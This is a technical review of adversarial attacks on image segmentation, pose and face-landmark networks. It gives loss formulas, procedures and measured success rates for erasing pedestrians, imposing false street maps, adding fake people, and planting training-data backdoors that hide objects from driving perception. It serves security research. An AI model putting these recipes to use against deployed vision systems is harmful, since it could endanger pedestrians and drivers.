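Here $x_k$ is a training image, $y_k^{*}$ is its target map and $m$ is the number of images. At each step, the attacker adds the current pattern to every image, averages the gradients and uses the result to move the predictions closer to their target maps. Sixty steps over 1,700 images require 102,000 gradient computations, but the attacker does them only once. The method needs no human annotations, so the attacker can use any collection of street pictures.

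A pattern fitted to a fixed set of images may fail on new ones. The perturbation has about 1.6 million adjustable values (1024 × 512 pixels with three colour values each), enough to fit details of the training images. Metzen and colleagues therefore optimised a 512 × 512 tile and placed two copies side by side. This halves the number of values and forces the same pattern to work on both halves of the image.

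Smaller tiles hid more pedestrian pixels in new images but preserved less of the background. Using more training images also hid more pedestrian pixels. On the training images, the attack hid nearly all pedestrian pixels regardless of tile size and number of images, so its failures on new images came mostly from overfitting.

The 75% confidence cut-off is especially useful for selective erasure because nearly all of the background already has the desired label. Confident background pixels add nothing to the loss unless the perturbation pushes their confidence below the cut-off, so the gradient depends more on the pedestrian pixels.

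### Why the pedestrians need so much weight

Pedestrians cover so little of a typical street picture that an ordinary average loss mostly measures the background. Metzen and colleagues corrected this with a weight ω (omega):

$$L_\omega=\frac{1}{|I|}\Big(\omega\sum_{i\in \text{person}}\ell_i+(1-\omega)\sum_{i\in \text{background}}\ell_i\Big)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss at pixel $i$ and $|I|$ is the number of pixels. Setting ω = 1 optimizes only for hiding pedestrians, and setting ω = 0 optimizes only for preserving the background. A weight of 0.5 gives the same balance as the ordinary loss.

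A 1024 × 512 image has 524,288 pixels. Suppose pedestrians cover 5,000 of them, about 1%, and every pixel has the same loss. Without weighting, the pedestrian pixels account for about 1% of the total loss. With ω = 0.99, they contribute 0.99 × 5,000 = 4,950 and the background contributes 0.01 × 519,288 ≈ 5,193, so the two are nearly balanced.

A distant pedestrian might cover only 200 pixels. With a weight of ω = 0.99, that person would account for less than 4% of the loss. Raising ω to 0.9999 would increase the share to 79%.

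The next table gives these shares for each weight, followed by the results Metzen and colleagues measured on unseen images at ε = 10.

| Weight ω | Share of loss, 5,000 person pixels | Share of loss, 200 person pixels | Measured: pedestrian pixels hidden | Measured: background pixels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.04% | 41% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 0.3% | 70% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 49% | 4% | 83% | 91% |
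| 0.999 | 91% | 28% | 88% | 89% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 79% | 92% | 86% |

Without the weight, the network still labels more than half of the pedestrian pixels as pedestrians. Each increase in the weight hides more of them but also disturbs more of the background. In the picture with 5,000 pedestrian pixels, going from no weight to a weight of 0.9 would hide another 1,450 of them and disturb about 10,000 background pixels, or about 7 for each one hidden. Going from 0.99 to 0.9999 would hide only 450 more and disturb about 26,000 background pixels, or nearly 60 for each one hidden.

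### How much noise does universal erasure need?

Metzen and colleagues also varied the budget, with ω fixed at 0.9999.

| ε | Training: pedestrian pixels hidden | Training: background kept | Unseen: pedestrian pixels hidden | Unseen: background kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 95% | 34% | 94% |
| 5 | 93% | 84% | 81% | 85% |
| 10 | 100% | 87% | 92% | 86% |
| 20 | 100% | 89% | 93% | 87% |

At ε = 2, the pattern is too weak to hide most pedestrian pixels, even in the images it was fitted to. At ε = 10, it hides all of them in the training images and 92% in new images. Doubling ε to 20 gains only one percentage point on new images, because stronger noise doesn't reduce overfitting. Most attackers would have little reason to go beyond ε = 10, which Metzen and colleagues describe as perceptible only on closer inspection.

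The background figure is less impressive when converted to pixel counts. If 86% of the 519,288 background pixels keep their labels, about 73,000 change. The attack hides about 4,600 pedestrian pixels in the same picture, so it changes roughly 16 background pixels for each one it hides. Some changes may be harmless, such as building turning into vegetation, but the measure counts them the same as road turning into car.

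Metzen and colleagues found the resulting maps patchy and thought a person who looked closely would probably become suspicious. This weakens the claim that the attack is inconspicuous, at least for the universal version. When they computed a separate perturbation for each image, they achieved both goals almost perfectly. The patchiness therefore comes mostly from using one pattern for every scene.

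Removing pedestrians is much easier if the rest of the map doesn't have to stay the same. *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks* demonstrates this on ICNet with Fast Feature Fool, a method that computes a universal perturbation without using any street images. It does this by maximizing the network's response in every layer. In all four example images, pedestrians and cars disappeared, but the maps no longer looked realistic.

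As a compromise between universal and image-specific noise, Chen and colleagues trained a second network, called a generator, to produce a perturbation for each image in one pass. Against an FCN network on Cityscapes, with a budget of 10, the generator's perturbations changed the predicted labels of 74.7% of the person and rider pixels and preserved those of 91.4% of the other pixels. On BDD100K, another driving dataset, the figures were 66.6% and 97.1%.

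That generator was 4% the size of the network it attacked. A generator twice the target's size changed more than 96% of the chosen pixels, but Chen and colleagues do not report a matching figure for the background. The larger generator would also need more computing time per frame.

### Hidden pixels are not hidden people

A result of 92% means that the attack hid 92% of the pedestrian pixels, not 92% of the pedestrians. Suppose one nearby pedestrian covers 4,600 pixels and four distant ones cover 100 each. An attack that erases only the nearby person hides 92% of the pixels but leaves four of the five people in the scene.

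The attack might also hide 92% of each person. The nearby pedestrian would then still have 368 pixels labelled person, about a 19 × 19 patch, and each distant one would have eight. Whether a vehicle would brake for such fragments depends on the software that reads the map. Chen and colleagues also noticed such remnants where people had been.

Neither Fischer et al. nor Metzen et al. report how many whole pedestrians vanished. A useful test would count a person as erased only if fewer than some small number of their pixels were still labeled as pedestrian, and would report results for near and distant people separately.

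The class that replaces the pedestrian also matters, because a vehicle should avoid hitting riders and cars too. Metzen and colleagues count a pedestrian pixel as hidden if it receives any other class, including these. The nearest-neighbour rule is likely to relabel a pedestrian as a car beside parked cars, as in the small map above. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the pedestrian pixels became a mixture of building, car, sidewalk and road.

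Averaging results over pixels can also make a network look safer than it is. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) shows images in which some attacks caused networks to misclassify all the foreground pixels, even networks trained on perturbed images to resist attack.

The choice of network is another limitation. Fischer and colleagues used a version of FCN-8s with a mean IoU of 55.5%, and Metzen and colleagues used one with 64.8%. The networks in more recent tests reach about 80% on Cityscapes.

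### Does erasure work on newer networks?

Researchers have repeated pedestrian erasure on stronger networks, but they usually haven't measured both how many pedestrian pixels were erased and how much of the background stayed the same. The believable maps in *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks* came from the nearest-neighbour method on ICNet at ε = 10, but two example images are too few to show how often the method works. Chen and colleagues attacked two versions of DeepLabV3+, a stronger network than FCN, and reported overall success rates of 84% and 90% without separating hidden pixels from preserved ones.

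Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, also tried to delete pedestrians from DeepLabv3+'s output. With a much larger ε of 25.5, about 15% of all pixels were wrong under attack, compared with 7% on clean images. If pedestrians cover 1% of a picture, erasing all of them adds only one percentage point of error. Most of the extra errors were therefore probably in the background, as with Metzen and colleagues' universal pattern.

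They also found that an attack can be detected from the network's scores even when the label map looks plausible. Their detector uses entropy, which is low when the network is nearly certain of one class and high when it divides its score among several. Attacked regions tended to have higher entropy. By combining such measures over the whole image, the detector distinguished clean images from pedestrian-erased ones with up to 96.9% accuracy. The confidence cut-off may contribute to the higher entropy, since the attacker stops pushing a pixel's prediction toward the target class once its confidence reaches 75%.

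That accuracy is for the best decision threshold, and Maag and Fischer assumed that the attacker wasn't trying to fool the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to raise the network's confidence in the false labels.

*Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Maag, Resner and Fischer, 2024) extended the tests to five networks with mean IoUs of 77% to 82% on clean images. Two of them, SETR and SegFormer, are transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image to each other. They were often more robust to the attacks than the other networks, but still vulnerable. One attack aimed to make the networks label every pedestrian pixel as road, which is more dangerous than labelling it as whatever class is nearby. But the paper reports the error over all pixels, so its results don't show how many pedestrians disappeared.

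Weighting the loss may matter even more for transformers. *SwitchPatch* (2025) uses a visible patch to attack a single object and gives extra weight to the pixels the object covers. Without this weighting, the attack's success rate on SegFormer fell from between 76% and 88% to between 7% and 11%, depending on the scenario. The rate fell similarly on SETR, but by only two or three points on DeepLabV3. An attack with an unweighted loss could therefore make a transformer look much safer than it is.

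### Erasing one pedestrian through poisoned training data

An attacker who can tamper with the training data doesn't need the network's weights. In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) add a small shape, called a trigger, to some training images and change the labels to match the attacker's goal. In this kind of attack, called a backdoor, the trained network behaves normally unless an image contains the trigger.

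In what Zhang and colleagues call an instance-level attack, only the object carrying the trigger disappears from the segmentation map, while others of the same class keep their labels. One missing pedestrian out of ten would be harder to notice than all ten missing.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that pedestrians are harder to erase than cars. On BDD100K, their attack made ConvNeXt-T, a modern network, label cars as road with a success rate of 94%. The rate was 75% for people, 41% for riders and 1% for trains. They link these differences to how closely the network's internal features for each class resemble its features for road. The features for cars and road are unusually similar, so success at erasing cars is weak evidence that the same method will erase pedestrians.

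The success rate for cars also depended on the position of the trigger. It was 94% with the trigger at the centre of the car, 89% at a random place on it and 70% somewhere outside it. Fischer and colleagues used a very different method, but their experiment with noise only on the pedestrians also showed that changes on the object itself are especially effective.

### Making an object disappear throughout a video

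The newest universal perturbations target promptable models. A user picks out an object with a click, a box or a few words, and the model outlines it. The model then follows the object through a video by storing a description of it in memory and comparing later frames with that description.

Hiding an object in the first frame of a video doesn't always keep it hidden in later frames. Shen, Liu and Ding (2026), in *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*, found that earlier attacks could empty the visible outline while faint scores behind it still reached the model's memory, so the model could find the object again. Their attack corrupts the object's description in memory and makes the features used to locate the object in each new frame more uniform.

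With ε = 10, Shen and colleagues reduced the score of SAM3, a recent promptable model, from 92.2 to 8.4 out of 100 on the DAVIS17 video dataset. The score combines how well the predicted area and its boundary match the true ones. The best earlier method they compared, retrained under the same conditions, reduced it only to 55.4. The new attack at least halved the score on 89% of the frames that SAM3 normally tracked successfully.

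Word prompts are no safer. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) reports that a perturbation reduced mean IoU from 70.2% to 4.6% on videos in which the user names the object in words. The perturbation also worked, though less effectively, on datasets that the attacker hadn't used to compute it.

These attacks suppress whichever object the user chooses. A perturbation that hides a pedestrian would probably hide a car too, so its effect is closer to stopping the model from recognizing objects in general than to removing pedestrians while leaving the rest of the scene intact.

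## Can the attacker add objects or dictate a whole pose or scene?

An attacker who has a network's weights can add objects and dictate a whole pose or scene. Researchers have moved about 90% of a body's predicted joints into a pose they chose, and they have used a single fixed perturbation to make unrelated street images produce the same false segmentation map. Adding pedestrian pixels to a map worked somewhat more often than removing them. All of these attacks edit the digital image.

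### A loss built on the real measure of success

Most of the attacks described so far use the network's training loss, which is only a stand-in for the measure people care about. For body pose, that measure is usually PCKh, the share of predicted joints within half a head's size of their true positions. If an attack moves a predicted joint from 0.1 to 0.4 of a head's size from its true position, the training loss rises but PCKh stays the same.

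An attacker would prefer to lower PCKh directly, but it has no useful gradient. With 16 joints, it can take only 17 values, so a tiny change to the image almost always leaves it unchanged. Mean IoU has the same problem.

Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, solved this by multiplying the true measure by a probability that does have a gradient:

$$\bar\ell_H(x,y)=P_{\gamma\sim N(0,1)}\big[\,g(x,y)-g(x,\hat y)<\gamma\,\big]\cdot \ell(\hat y,y)$$

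In an untargeted attack, $y$ is the correct output, $\hat y$ is a wrong one, and $g$ is the network's score for each. The random number $\gamma$ comes from a standard normal distribution. The task loss $\ell$ is the true measure of error, such as the share of misplaced joints.

The first factor measures how close the network is to switching to $\hat y$. It is near 0 when the correct output scores much higher, 0.5 when the two outputs tie, and near 1 when the wrong output scores much higher. The second factor is the task loss, the damage a switch would do. The product never exceeds the task loss and approaches it as the wrong output's lead grows. Most training losses have no such link to the true measure.

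In the formula, $\hat y$ is normally the network's own prediction. If that prediction is still correct, the task loss is zero and the attacker has nothing to increase. For pose, Cisse and colleagues therefore set $\hat y$ to the highest-scoring position more than half a head's size from the correct one.

### Why the gradient is simple

Let $\delta = g(x,y)-g(x,\hat y)$ be the lead of the correct output. The task loss compares two fixed outputs, so it doesn't depend on their scores. Only the probability does:

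$$P[\delta<\gamma]=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\int_{\delta}^{\infty}e^{-v^2/2}\,dv$$

The derivative of an integral with respect to its lower limit is minus the integrand at that limit. Since $\delta$ rises with $g(x,y)$ and falls with $g(x,\hat y)$, the two derivatives are equal and opposite:

$$\frac{\partial \bar\ell_H}{\partial g(x,y)}=-\frac{e^{-\delta^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\ell(\hat y,y),\qquad \frac{\partial \bar\ell_H}{\partial g(x,\hat y)}=+\frac{e^{-\delta^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\ell(\hat y,y)$$

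The derivative with respect to every other output's score is zero. The attacker computes these two numbers and uses backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients through a network's layers, to find how each pixel should change. An older loss with a similarly close link to the task loss needed hundreds or thousands of network runs per step.

For a task loss of 1, the values are:

| Lead of the correct output, δ | Houdini loss | Size of the gradient |
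|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| −1 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| −2 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

The gradient is largest when the two outputs have nearly equal scores. It shrinks once the wrong output scores well above the correct one, which has a similar effect to Metzen and colleagues' confidence cut-off. It is also small when the correct output scores far higher, but Cisse and colleagues rescale the gradient at every step of their pose attack, so a small gradient still changes the image.

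In a targeted attack, $y$ is the output the attacker wants and $\hat y$ is the network's current prediction. The attacker lowers the loss, which raises the score of the desired output. Qiu and colleagues later used the Houdini loss in *SemanticAdv*.

### Breaking a pose and imposing another

Cisse and colleagues also tested the Houdini loss on body pose estimation, the closest task to face landmark detection that they tried. They attacked an hourglass network, a common heatmap design, on 3,000 pictures from the MPII pose dataset. PCKh fell to zero in about 100 steps with the Houdini loss, but hadn't reached zero after 300 steps with the training loss. The Houdini perturbation was also about half as strong, measured by the root-mean-square change in pixel values.

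The practical difference is smaller than it seems, because Shah and colleagues' ordinary attack also removed nearly all of the clean score in 100 steps. The Houdini loss mainly helps with the last few joints and makes the noise fainter.

A skeleton with a PCKh of zero can also look plausible. In one picture, 55 steps reduced PCKh from 81% to zero, but Cisse and colleagues found that the false poses generally looked plausible. The network made the kinds of mistake pose networks often make, such as confusing left and right limbs or combining joints from different people.

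The targeted attack used pairs of pictures and made the network output each person's pose for the other. In one example, the network gave a standing person the pose of someone lying down, and vice versa. These pictures show that large changes are possible, although the difficulty depends on how similar the two poses are. The Houdini loss helped much less here, and its final perturbation was only 11% weaker than the one from the training loss.

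Shah and colleagues measured how often such an attack works. For each picture, they randomly chose as the target a real pose from another picture in which no joint was close to the same joint in the first. An ordinary targeted attack with 100 steps at ε = 8 moved about 90% of the predicted joints to within half a head's size of their target positions.

With only 20 steps, the figure was 66% for a two-stage hourglass network and 61% for an eight-stage one. Each stage refines the previous one's heatmaps, so the attacker can also push the intermediate heatmaps towards the false pose. This raised the figures to 81% and 73%.

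Averaged over six networks, targeted attacks moved 82% of hips to their targets, compared with 52% of heads and 51% of wrists. Heads were also hard to move with untargeted attacks, which Shah and colleagues attribute to training pictures that nearly always show the head in about the same place. If they are right, face landmarks may be hard to move far, because a detector usually receives a tightly cropped face in which every landmark has a familiar position.

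More recent work hasn't extended this control to attackers who don't have the network's weights. The attack by Mroczek and Kepski queries a pose network up to 902 times per video frame, but it only pushes the pose away from the original, not toward one the attacker has chosen.

### Inventing people

An attack can also make networks that detect several people at once find people who aren't there. Shah and colleagues tested two such networks on 1,000 pictures from COCO, a large dataset of everyday scenes. One of them, which finds all the joints first and then groups them into people, detected an average of 2 people per picture before the attack and 119 after ten untargeted steps at ε = 8.

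The other network first draws a box around each person, and the attack targeted only that stage. This network's average rose only from 6.6 to 12.3. In one picture, both networks placed human skeletons on giraffes. The attacker didn't choose where the false people appeared, so this is evidence that it is easy to make the networks detect false people, but not that it is easy to control where they appear.

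### Imposing a chosen map on one picture

Cisse and colleagues also attacked Dilation10, a segmentation network, on Cityscapes. Their untargeted attack needed about 30% less noise to halve the mean IoU with the Houdini loss than with the training loss. They also ran targeted attacks, which try to make the network output a chosen segmentation map. By the end of these, the two losses needed nearly identical amounts of noise, four times what the finished untargeted attack needed.

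These figures measure the noise, not how closely the output matched the desired map. Cisse and colleagues show the match in individual pictures. In one, the network outputs the map of a different Cityscapes scene, and in another, the outline of a minion, a cartoon figure. The false map therefore doesn't have to resemble a street.

*Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2018) measured how closely the network's output matched another cartoon figure, Hello Kitty. It used the Houdini loss and an earlier attack, DAG, which keeps altering the image until the network assigns most pixels the desired class. In one experiment, at least 96% of the pixels in every altered image received the attacker's label.

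Their other targets included a more believable map, that of a real driving scene without any cars, which they imposed on pictures from BDD100K.

### One pattern that turns every street into the same street

Each of those attacks computes a new perturbation for every picture. Metzen and colleagues tested whether one universal perturbation could make the network output the same segmentation map for any picture. They chose the annotated map of one Cityscapes scene as the target and fitted the perturbation to all 2,975 training images. They did not need the extra weight on pedestrian pixels or the repeating tiles that they used to erase pedestrians.

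Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, repeated the experiment with the same desired map and type of network, FCN-8s. They trained one generator to produce a single perturbation for all images and another to produce a different perturbation for each image. The table shows the share of pixels in unseen images that received the attacker's label.

| ε | Metzen and colleagues, one pattern | Poursaeed and colleagues, one pattern | Poursaeed and colleagues, one per image |
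|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.9% | – | – |
| 5 | 80.3% | 79.5% | 87.0% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 92.1% | 96.3% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 97.2% | 98.2% |

Two different methods therefore gave nearly the same result. At ε = 10, the network outputs the segmentation of a different street, although a person still clearly sees the original one in the image.

Part of the 60.9% at ε = 2 is probably coincidence. Most pictures taken from a car have road at the bottom and buildings or trees above it, so the maps of two unrelated streets already agree on many pixels. The 91.0% at ε = 10 still leaves about 47,000 wrong pixels in a 1024 × 512 image, enough to contain several nearby pedestrians, so the attack might impose most of the false street and leave a real person visible in it.

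Overfitting hardly mattered here, though it was a problem when Metzen and colleagues erased pedestrians. At ε = 10, the pattern achieved 92.7% on the training images, less than two points more than on new ones. They suggest this is because they used many images and the target map was always the same. When they applied the pattern to CamVid, another street dataset, 78% of pixels still received the attacker's label.

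The adversarial noise itself looks like the false scene. Areas meant to become buildings or fences contain mostly horizontal and vertical edges, and when Metzen and colleagues gave the network the noise alone, its output strongly resembled the desired map. They suggest that the attack exploits these networks' useful ability to recognise objects even at low contrast, which lets the faint noise outweigh the real scene.

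Shah and colleagues saw something similar in universal perturbations for body pose. The perturbations contained shapes like limbs, heads and shoulders, and they often made the network output much the same skeleton for different people, although the attack wasn't aimed at any particular pose.

The attacker's control over the result didn't transfer to PSPNet, a different segmentation network. Metzen and colleagues' pattern ruined PSPNet's output, cutting the mean IoU with the true map from 75.8% to 8.8%, but the IoU with the attacker's map was only 9.5%.

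### Adding and moving pedestrians

An attacker can also change only part of the real scene. Chen and colleagues trained their generator to remove, add and move people. To add a person, the attacker takes a person-shaped mask from elsewhere, places it on the network's own prediction and labels the pixels inside it as person. To move people, the attacker removes the real ones and adds false ones elsewhere.

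The generator then learns to produce noise that gives the edited map. It also has a second output, the regulariser, which has to segment the original picture correctly. Chen and colleagues reasoned that a network that can recognise the layout of a scene should be better at altering it. Without the regulariser, the share of person pixels removed fell by 8 to 12 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

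Each cell below gives the share of chosen pixels that received the desired label, then the share of other pixels that kept their labels. The attacked network was FCN, with ε = 10. Mapillary is another collection of street pictures.

| Dataset | Remove people | Add people | Move people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 74.7% / 91.4% | 91.3% / 92.8% | 67.7% / 88.7% |
| BDD100K | 66.6% / 97.1% | 68.7% / 92.5% | 66.5% / 90.6% |
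| Mapillary | 68.4% / 96.4% | 78.7% / 88.6% | 56.1% / 85.4% |

Adding people changed more of the chosen pixels than removing them on all three datasets. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the generator doesn't have to determine which background class should replace each person. But on BDD100K and Mapillary, adding people also disturbed more of the rest of the map, perhaps because the false people didn't fit their surroundings.

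Moving people was the hardest task. On Cityscapes and Mapillary, its success rate was well below that of removing or adding people alone, probably because the two changes interfere with each other. In the example picture, three false people appear, but parts of the real ones remain.

The attack also worked on DeepLabV3+. With one version of the network, the overall success rate was 87% for adding people and 81% for moving them. With a larger version, the rates were 97% and 85%. If these rates count every pixel, a high score could mostly reflect an unchanged background.

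### Obstacles and free road

An attack that adds a false obstacle to the segmentation could make a car brake needlessly, and one that adds false free road could make it drive into something. Later work has produced both errors, mostly without adding faint noise to the whole image. *SemanticAdv* edits an image's attributes, and other researchers have used printed patterns, camera interference and tampered training data.

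*Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a visible pattern that makes a network label the middle of the road as fence or sidewalk, and warns that this could cause emergency braking or abrupt turns. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes IPatch, a pattern meant to insert an object or a custom shape at a chosen place some distance from the pattern.

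Electromagnetic interference with a camera can also produce false free road. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (2025) shows examples in which a network marks oncoming lanes as drivable, and others in which much of the drivable area disappears. The attacker causes these errors but doesn't choose the resulting segmentation map, and so has much less control than Metzen and colleagues had.

An attacker who tampers with training data can choose the false label. *ConSeg* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes networks label riders as road, with 10% of the training images poisoned by default. Zhang and colleagues found that their backdoor could get cars labeled as sky, so the false class doesn't have to resemble the real one.

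The results for whole maps and added people were measured on convolutional networks, which analyse an image by combining information from small neighbourhoods of pixels. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) reports that transformers are now the mainstream choice for segmentation in automated driving and calls their robustness an open problem. The 91% figure may therefore not apply to the networks in newer vehicles.

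### Which goals suit a fixed camera, and which a moving one?

If the camera is fixed, the attacker can save the map the network outputs at a quiet moment and impose it from then on, as in Metzen and colleagues' example of a burglary. This should be easier than what they tested, because the saved map would already match the scene except where something had changed. Cityscapes has no fixed-camera footage, so they imposed the map of an unrelated street instead.

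A universal pattern is also more practical than a generator for live video. Poursaeed and colleagues' generators took 0.13 or 0.34 seconds to make a perturbation for one picture, and a 20-frame-per-second camera would deliver roughly three to seven frames in that time.

On a moving vehicle, the false map has to change with the view. Attacks that erase people already allow for this, but adding a pedestrian is harder. If a car travels at 10 metres per second towards a false pedestrian 40 metres ahead, the pedestrian should be twice as tall and cover four times as many pixels after two seconds. The attacker therefore needs a sequence of about 40 masks that grow at the right rate.

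If the attacker uses the same mask in every frame, the false pedestrian stays the same size and seems to move ahead of the car at the same speed. Software that tracks objects over time might predict no collision, while software that reacts to single frames might brake. Chen and colleagues tested separate images, so their success rates don't show whether an attacker could keep a false pedestrian convincing throughout a car's approach.

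## Can a natural-looking edit push landmarks out of a region or hide a pedestrian?

An attacker with a detector's weights can probably push most of a face's landmarks out of the middle of the picture by adding what looks like an ordinary pair of glasses. This is uncertain because Qiu and colleagues, who tested it with their SemanticAdv method, defined their score in a way that contradicts their goal. Their evidence for hiding a pedestrian is much weaker, consisting of one example picture and an average score that doesn't show whether any pedestrian disappeared.

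### An edit in place of noise

Unlike most of the attacks described so far, SemanticAdv sets no limit ε on changes to pixel values. Adding dark-framed glasses to a pale face can change a pixel value by more than 100, ten times a typical limit, but a viewer who notices the glasses has no reason to suspect an attack.

The attacker makes the edit with a generator, a network that produces pictures. For faces, Qiu and colleagues used StarGAN, which redraws a portrait to match a list of attributes such as glasses, pale skin or a smile. Each attribute is set to 0 (absent) or 1 (present), so changing the entry for glasses from 0 to 1 should give the same person wearing glasses.

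StarGAN's encoder turns the portrait and the list into a feature map, a block of numbers that describes the face to be drawn, and its decoder turns the feature map into a picture. SemanticAdv changes the numbers in the feature map before the decoder uses them.

A generator rarely reproduces a face exactly, even when the attacker changes no attributes. Qiu and colleagues therefore first search for a slightly altered input whose reconstruction matches the original photograph, and encode that instead. Without this step, the picture would also change in ways unrelated to the chosen attribute.

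### One dial or 400,000

The simplest attack of this kind sets one attribute partway, such as glasses at 0.3, and searches for a setting that fools the target network. Qiu and colleagues tried this on face verification, in which a network decides whether two pictures show the same person. They edited one person's picture to try to make the network accept it as someone else. Adjusting one attribute almost never worked, with success rates between 0.08% and 0.31% on four networks.

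SemanticAdv instead blends two feature maps, one for the original face and one for the face with the new attribute:

$$f^{*}=\alpha\odot G_{\text{enc}}(x,c)+(1-\alpha)\odot G_{\text{enc}}(x,c^{\text{new}}),\qquad x^{\text{adv}}=G_{\text{dec}}(f^{*})$$

Here $x$ is the portrait, $c$ is its list of attributes and $c^{\text{new}}$ is the list with one attribute changed. $G_{\text{enc}}$ and $G_{\text{dec}}$ are the encoder and decoder. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so each number in the feature map has its own weight in $\alpha$, between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 keeps the original value and 0 uses the edited one.

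The feature map that Qiu and colleagues chose has 512 channels, each a grid of 28 × 28 numbers, so the attacker has 401,408 weights to adjust. Three of them might look like this:

| Feature | Original face | Face with glasses | Weight | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| B | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| C | 3.0 | 3.0 | any | 3.0 |

Feature C can't change, because adding glasses doesn't affect it. Every feature has to stay between its original and edited values, so the chosen attribute limits the attack, much as ε limits a noise attack. This fits the pictures from Qiu and colleagues, where the changes appeared mostly in the parts of the face related to the attribute, while the noise from an ordinary attack spread evenly over the image.

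Against one of the verification networks, the blend raised the success rate from 0.08% to 100%. Where the attacker blends also mattered in a harder test, with a threshold that lets through only one stranger in 10,000. Blending just before the decoder starts enlarging the feature map succeeded 99.45% of the time, compared with 73.52% for blending two enlargement steps later.

### Keeping the blend smooth

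With so many free weights, the attacker could produce a patchwork that no longer looks like a face. Qiu and colleagues discourage this by penalising differences between neighbouring weights:

$$L_{\text{smooth}}(\alpha)=\sum_{h,w}\lVert\alpha_{h+1,w}-\alpha_{h,w}\rVert_2^2+\sum_{h,w}\lVert\alpha_{h,w+1}-\alpha_{h,w}\rVert_2^2$$

Here $h$ and $w$ are the row and column in the grid. In a row of four weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, only one pair of neighbours differs, so the penalty is 0.6² = 0.36. If the same weights alternate as 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, all three pairs differ and the penalty is 3 × 0.36 = 1.08. The attack therefore favours patches with nearly constant weights.

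The penalty compares neighbours only within a channel. At any point on the face, the 512 channels can still have completely different weights, so the attacker has a lot of freedom even when the blend is smooth across the picture.

### Searching for the weights

The attacker looks for the weights that make the total loss as small as possible:

$$L=L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda L_{\text{smooth}}$$

For landmarks and segmentation, $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the Houdini loss, which falls as the network's output approaches the one the attacker wants. Qiu and colleagues set λ to 0.01. An attack on a landmark detector then works as follows:

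1. The attacker picks an attribute and computes the two feature maps.
2. The attacker blends them with the current weights and decodes the result into a picture.
3. The detector locates the landmarks in that picture, and the attacker computes the loss for the desired positions.
4. Backpropagation through the detector and the decoder shows how each weight affects the loss.
5. The attacker adjusts the weights with Adam, a standard optimiser, and returns to step 2, for up to 2,000 steps.

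Step 4 requires the detector's weights, so this is a white-box attack. It also takes up to 2,000 steps per picture, which is far too slow for live video.

The glasses themselves contribute little to the attack. In the verification experiments, Qiu and colleagues also tested edited faces without optimising the blend weights. These fooled the networks at most 0.31% of the time, even when success with any one of the 17 attributes counted. The edit gives the attacker room to change the picture and makes the change look innocent, but the attack works because the blend is optimised, so wearing a real pair of glasses does not reproduce it.

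### Rotating the eyes

Qiu and colleagues attacked FAN, a heatmap detector that locates 68 facial landmarks. They used faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and set two goals. In "Rotating Eyes", the attacker tries to make FAN output eye coordinates rotated 90 degrees counter-clockwise. In "Out of Region", the attacker tries to push every landmark out of a box in the middle of the portrait.

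The supplement gives the results for eight attributes, sorted here from most to least effective:

| Attribute changed | Rotating Eyes: NME | Out of Region: ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None (no attack) | 28.04% | 45.98% |
| Eyeglasses | 8.58% | 7.51% |
| Pale skin | 10.72% | 13.51% |
| Rosy cheeks | 13.24% | 16.65% |
| Blond hair | 14.03% | 17.42% |
| Bangs | 15.99% | 20.03% |
| Young | 17.28% | 23.04% |
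| Smiling | 19.21% | 25.44% |
| Arched eyebrows | 23.42% | 33.85% |

For Rotating Eyes, Qiu and colleagues measure the error (NME) as the distance from the "ground-truth" landmarks, divided by the square root of the area of the box around the face. The figures make sense if "ground truth" means the attacker's rotated coordinates, so that a lower NME means a more successful attack. It can't mean the true positions, because FAN would then be off by 28% of the face's size on unaltered pictures, and the attack would make it more accurate.

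On that reading, adding glasses reduced the average distance to the target by 69%, while arching the eyebrows reduced it by only 16%. Even the best result is imprecise, with an average miss of 8.58% of the face's size. That is nearly half the width of an eye, which is roughly a fifth as wide as a face.

Because FAN takes landmark positions from heatmaps, the average may combine landmarks that jumped to their targets with others that stayed where they were, as many did in Yao and colleagues' attack on X-rays. Qiu and colleagues don't report a median or the share of landmarks that reached their targets, either of which would show whether this happened.

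They also don't say which point the eyes turn around. Turning each eye about its own centre would move its corners by about 14% of the face's width, and the points on the lids by less, so the starting distance of 28% is too large for that. The two eyes probably turned together around a shared centre, which would put one above the other. A person would immediately see that this is wrong, and simple software could detect it too.

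The starting distance also suggests that the score covers only the eye landmarks. If it averaged over all 68 landmarks and the 56 outside the eyes had to stay in place, the 12 eye landmarks would have to start more than one and a half face-widths from their targets. The result is therefore evidence that an edit can move the eye landmarks towards a chosen arrangement, but not that the nose, mouth and jaw landmarks stay in place.

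### Are the landmarks outside the box or inside it?

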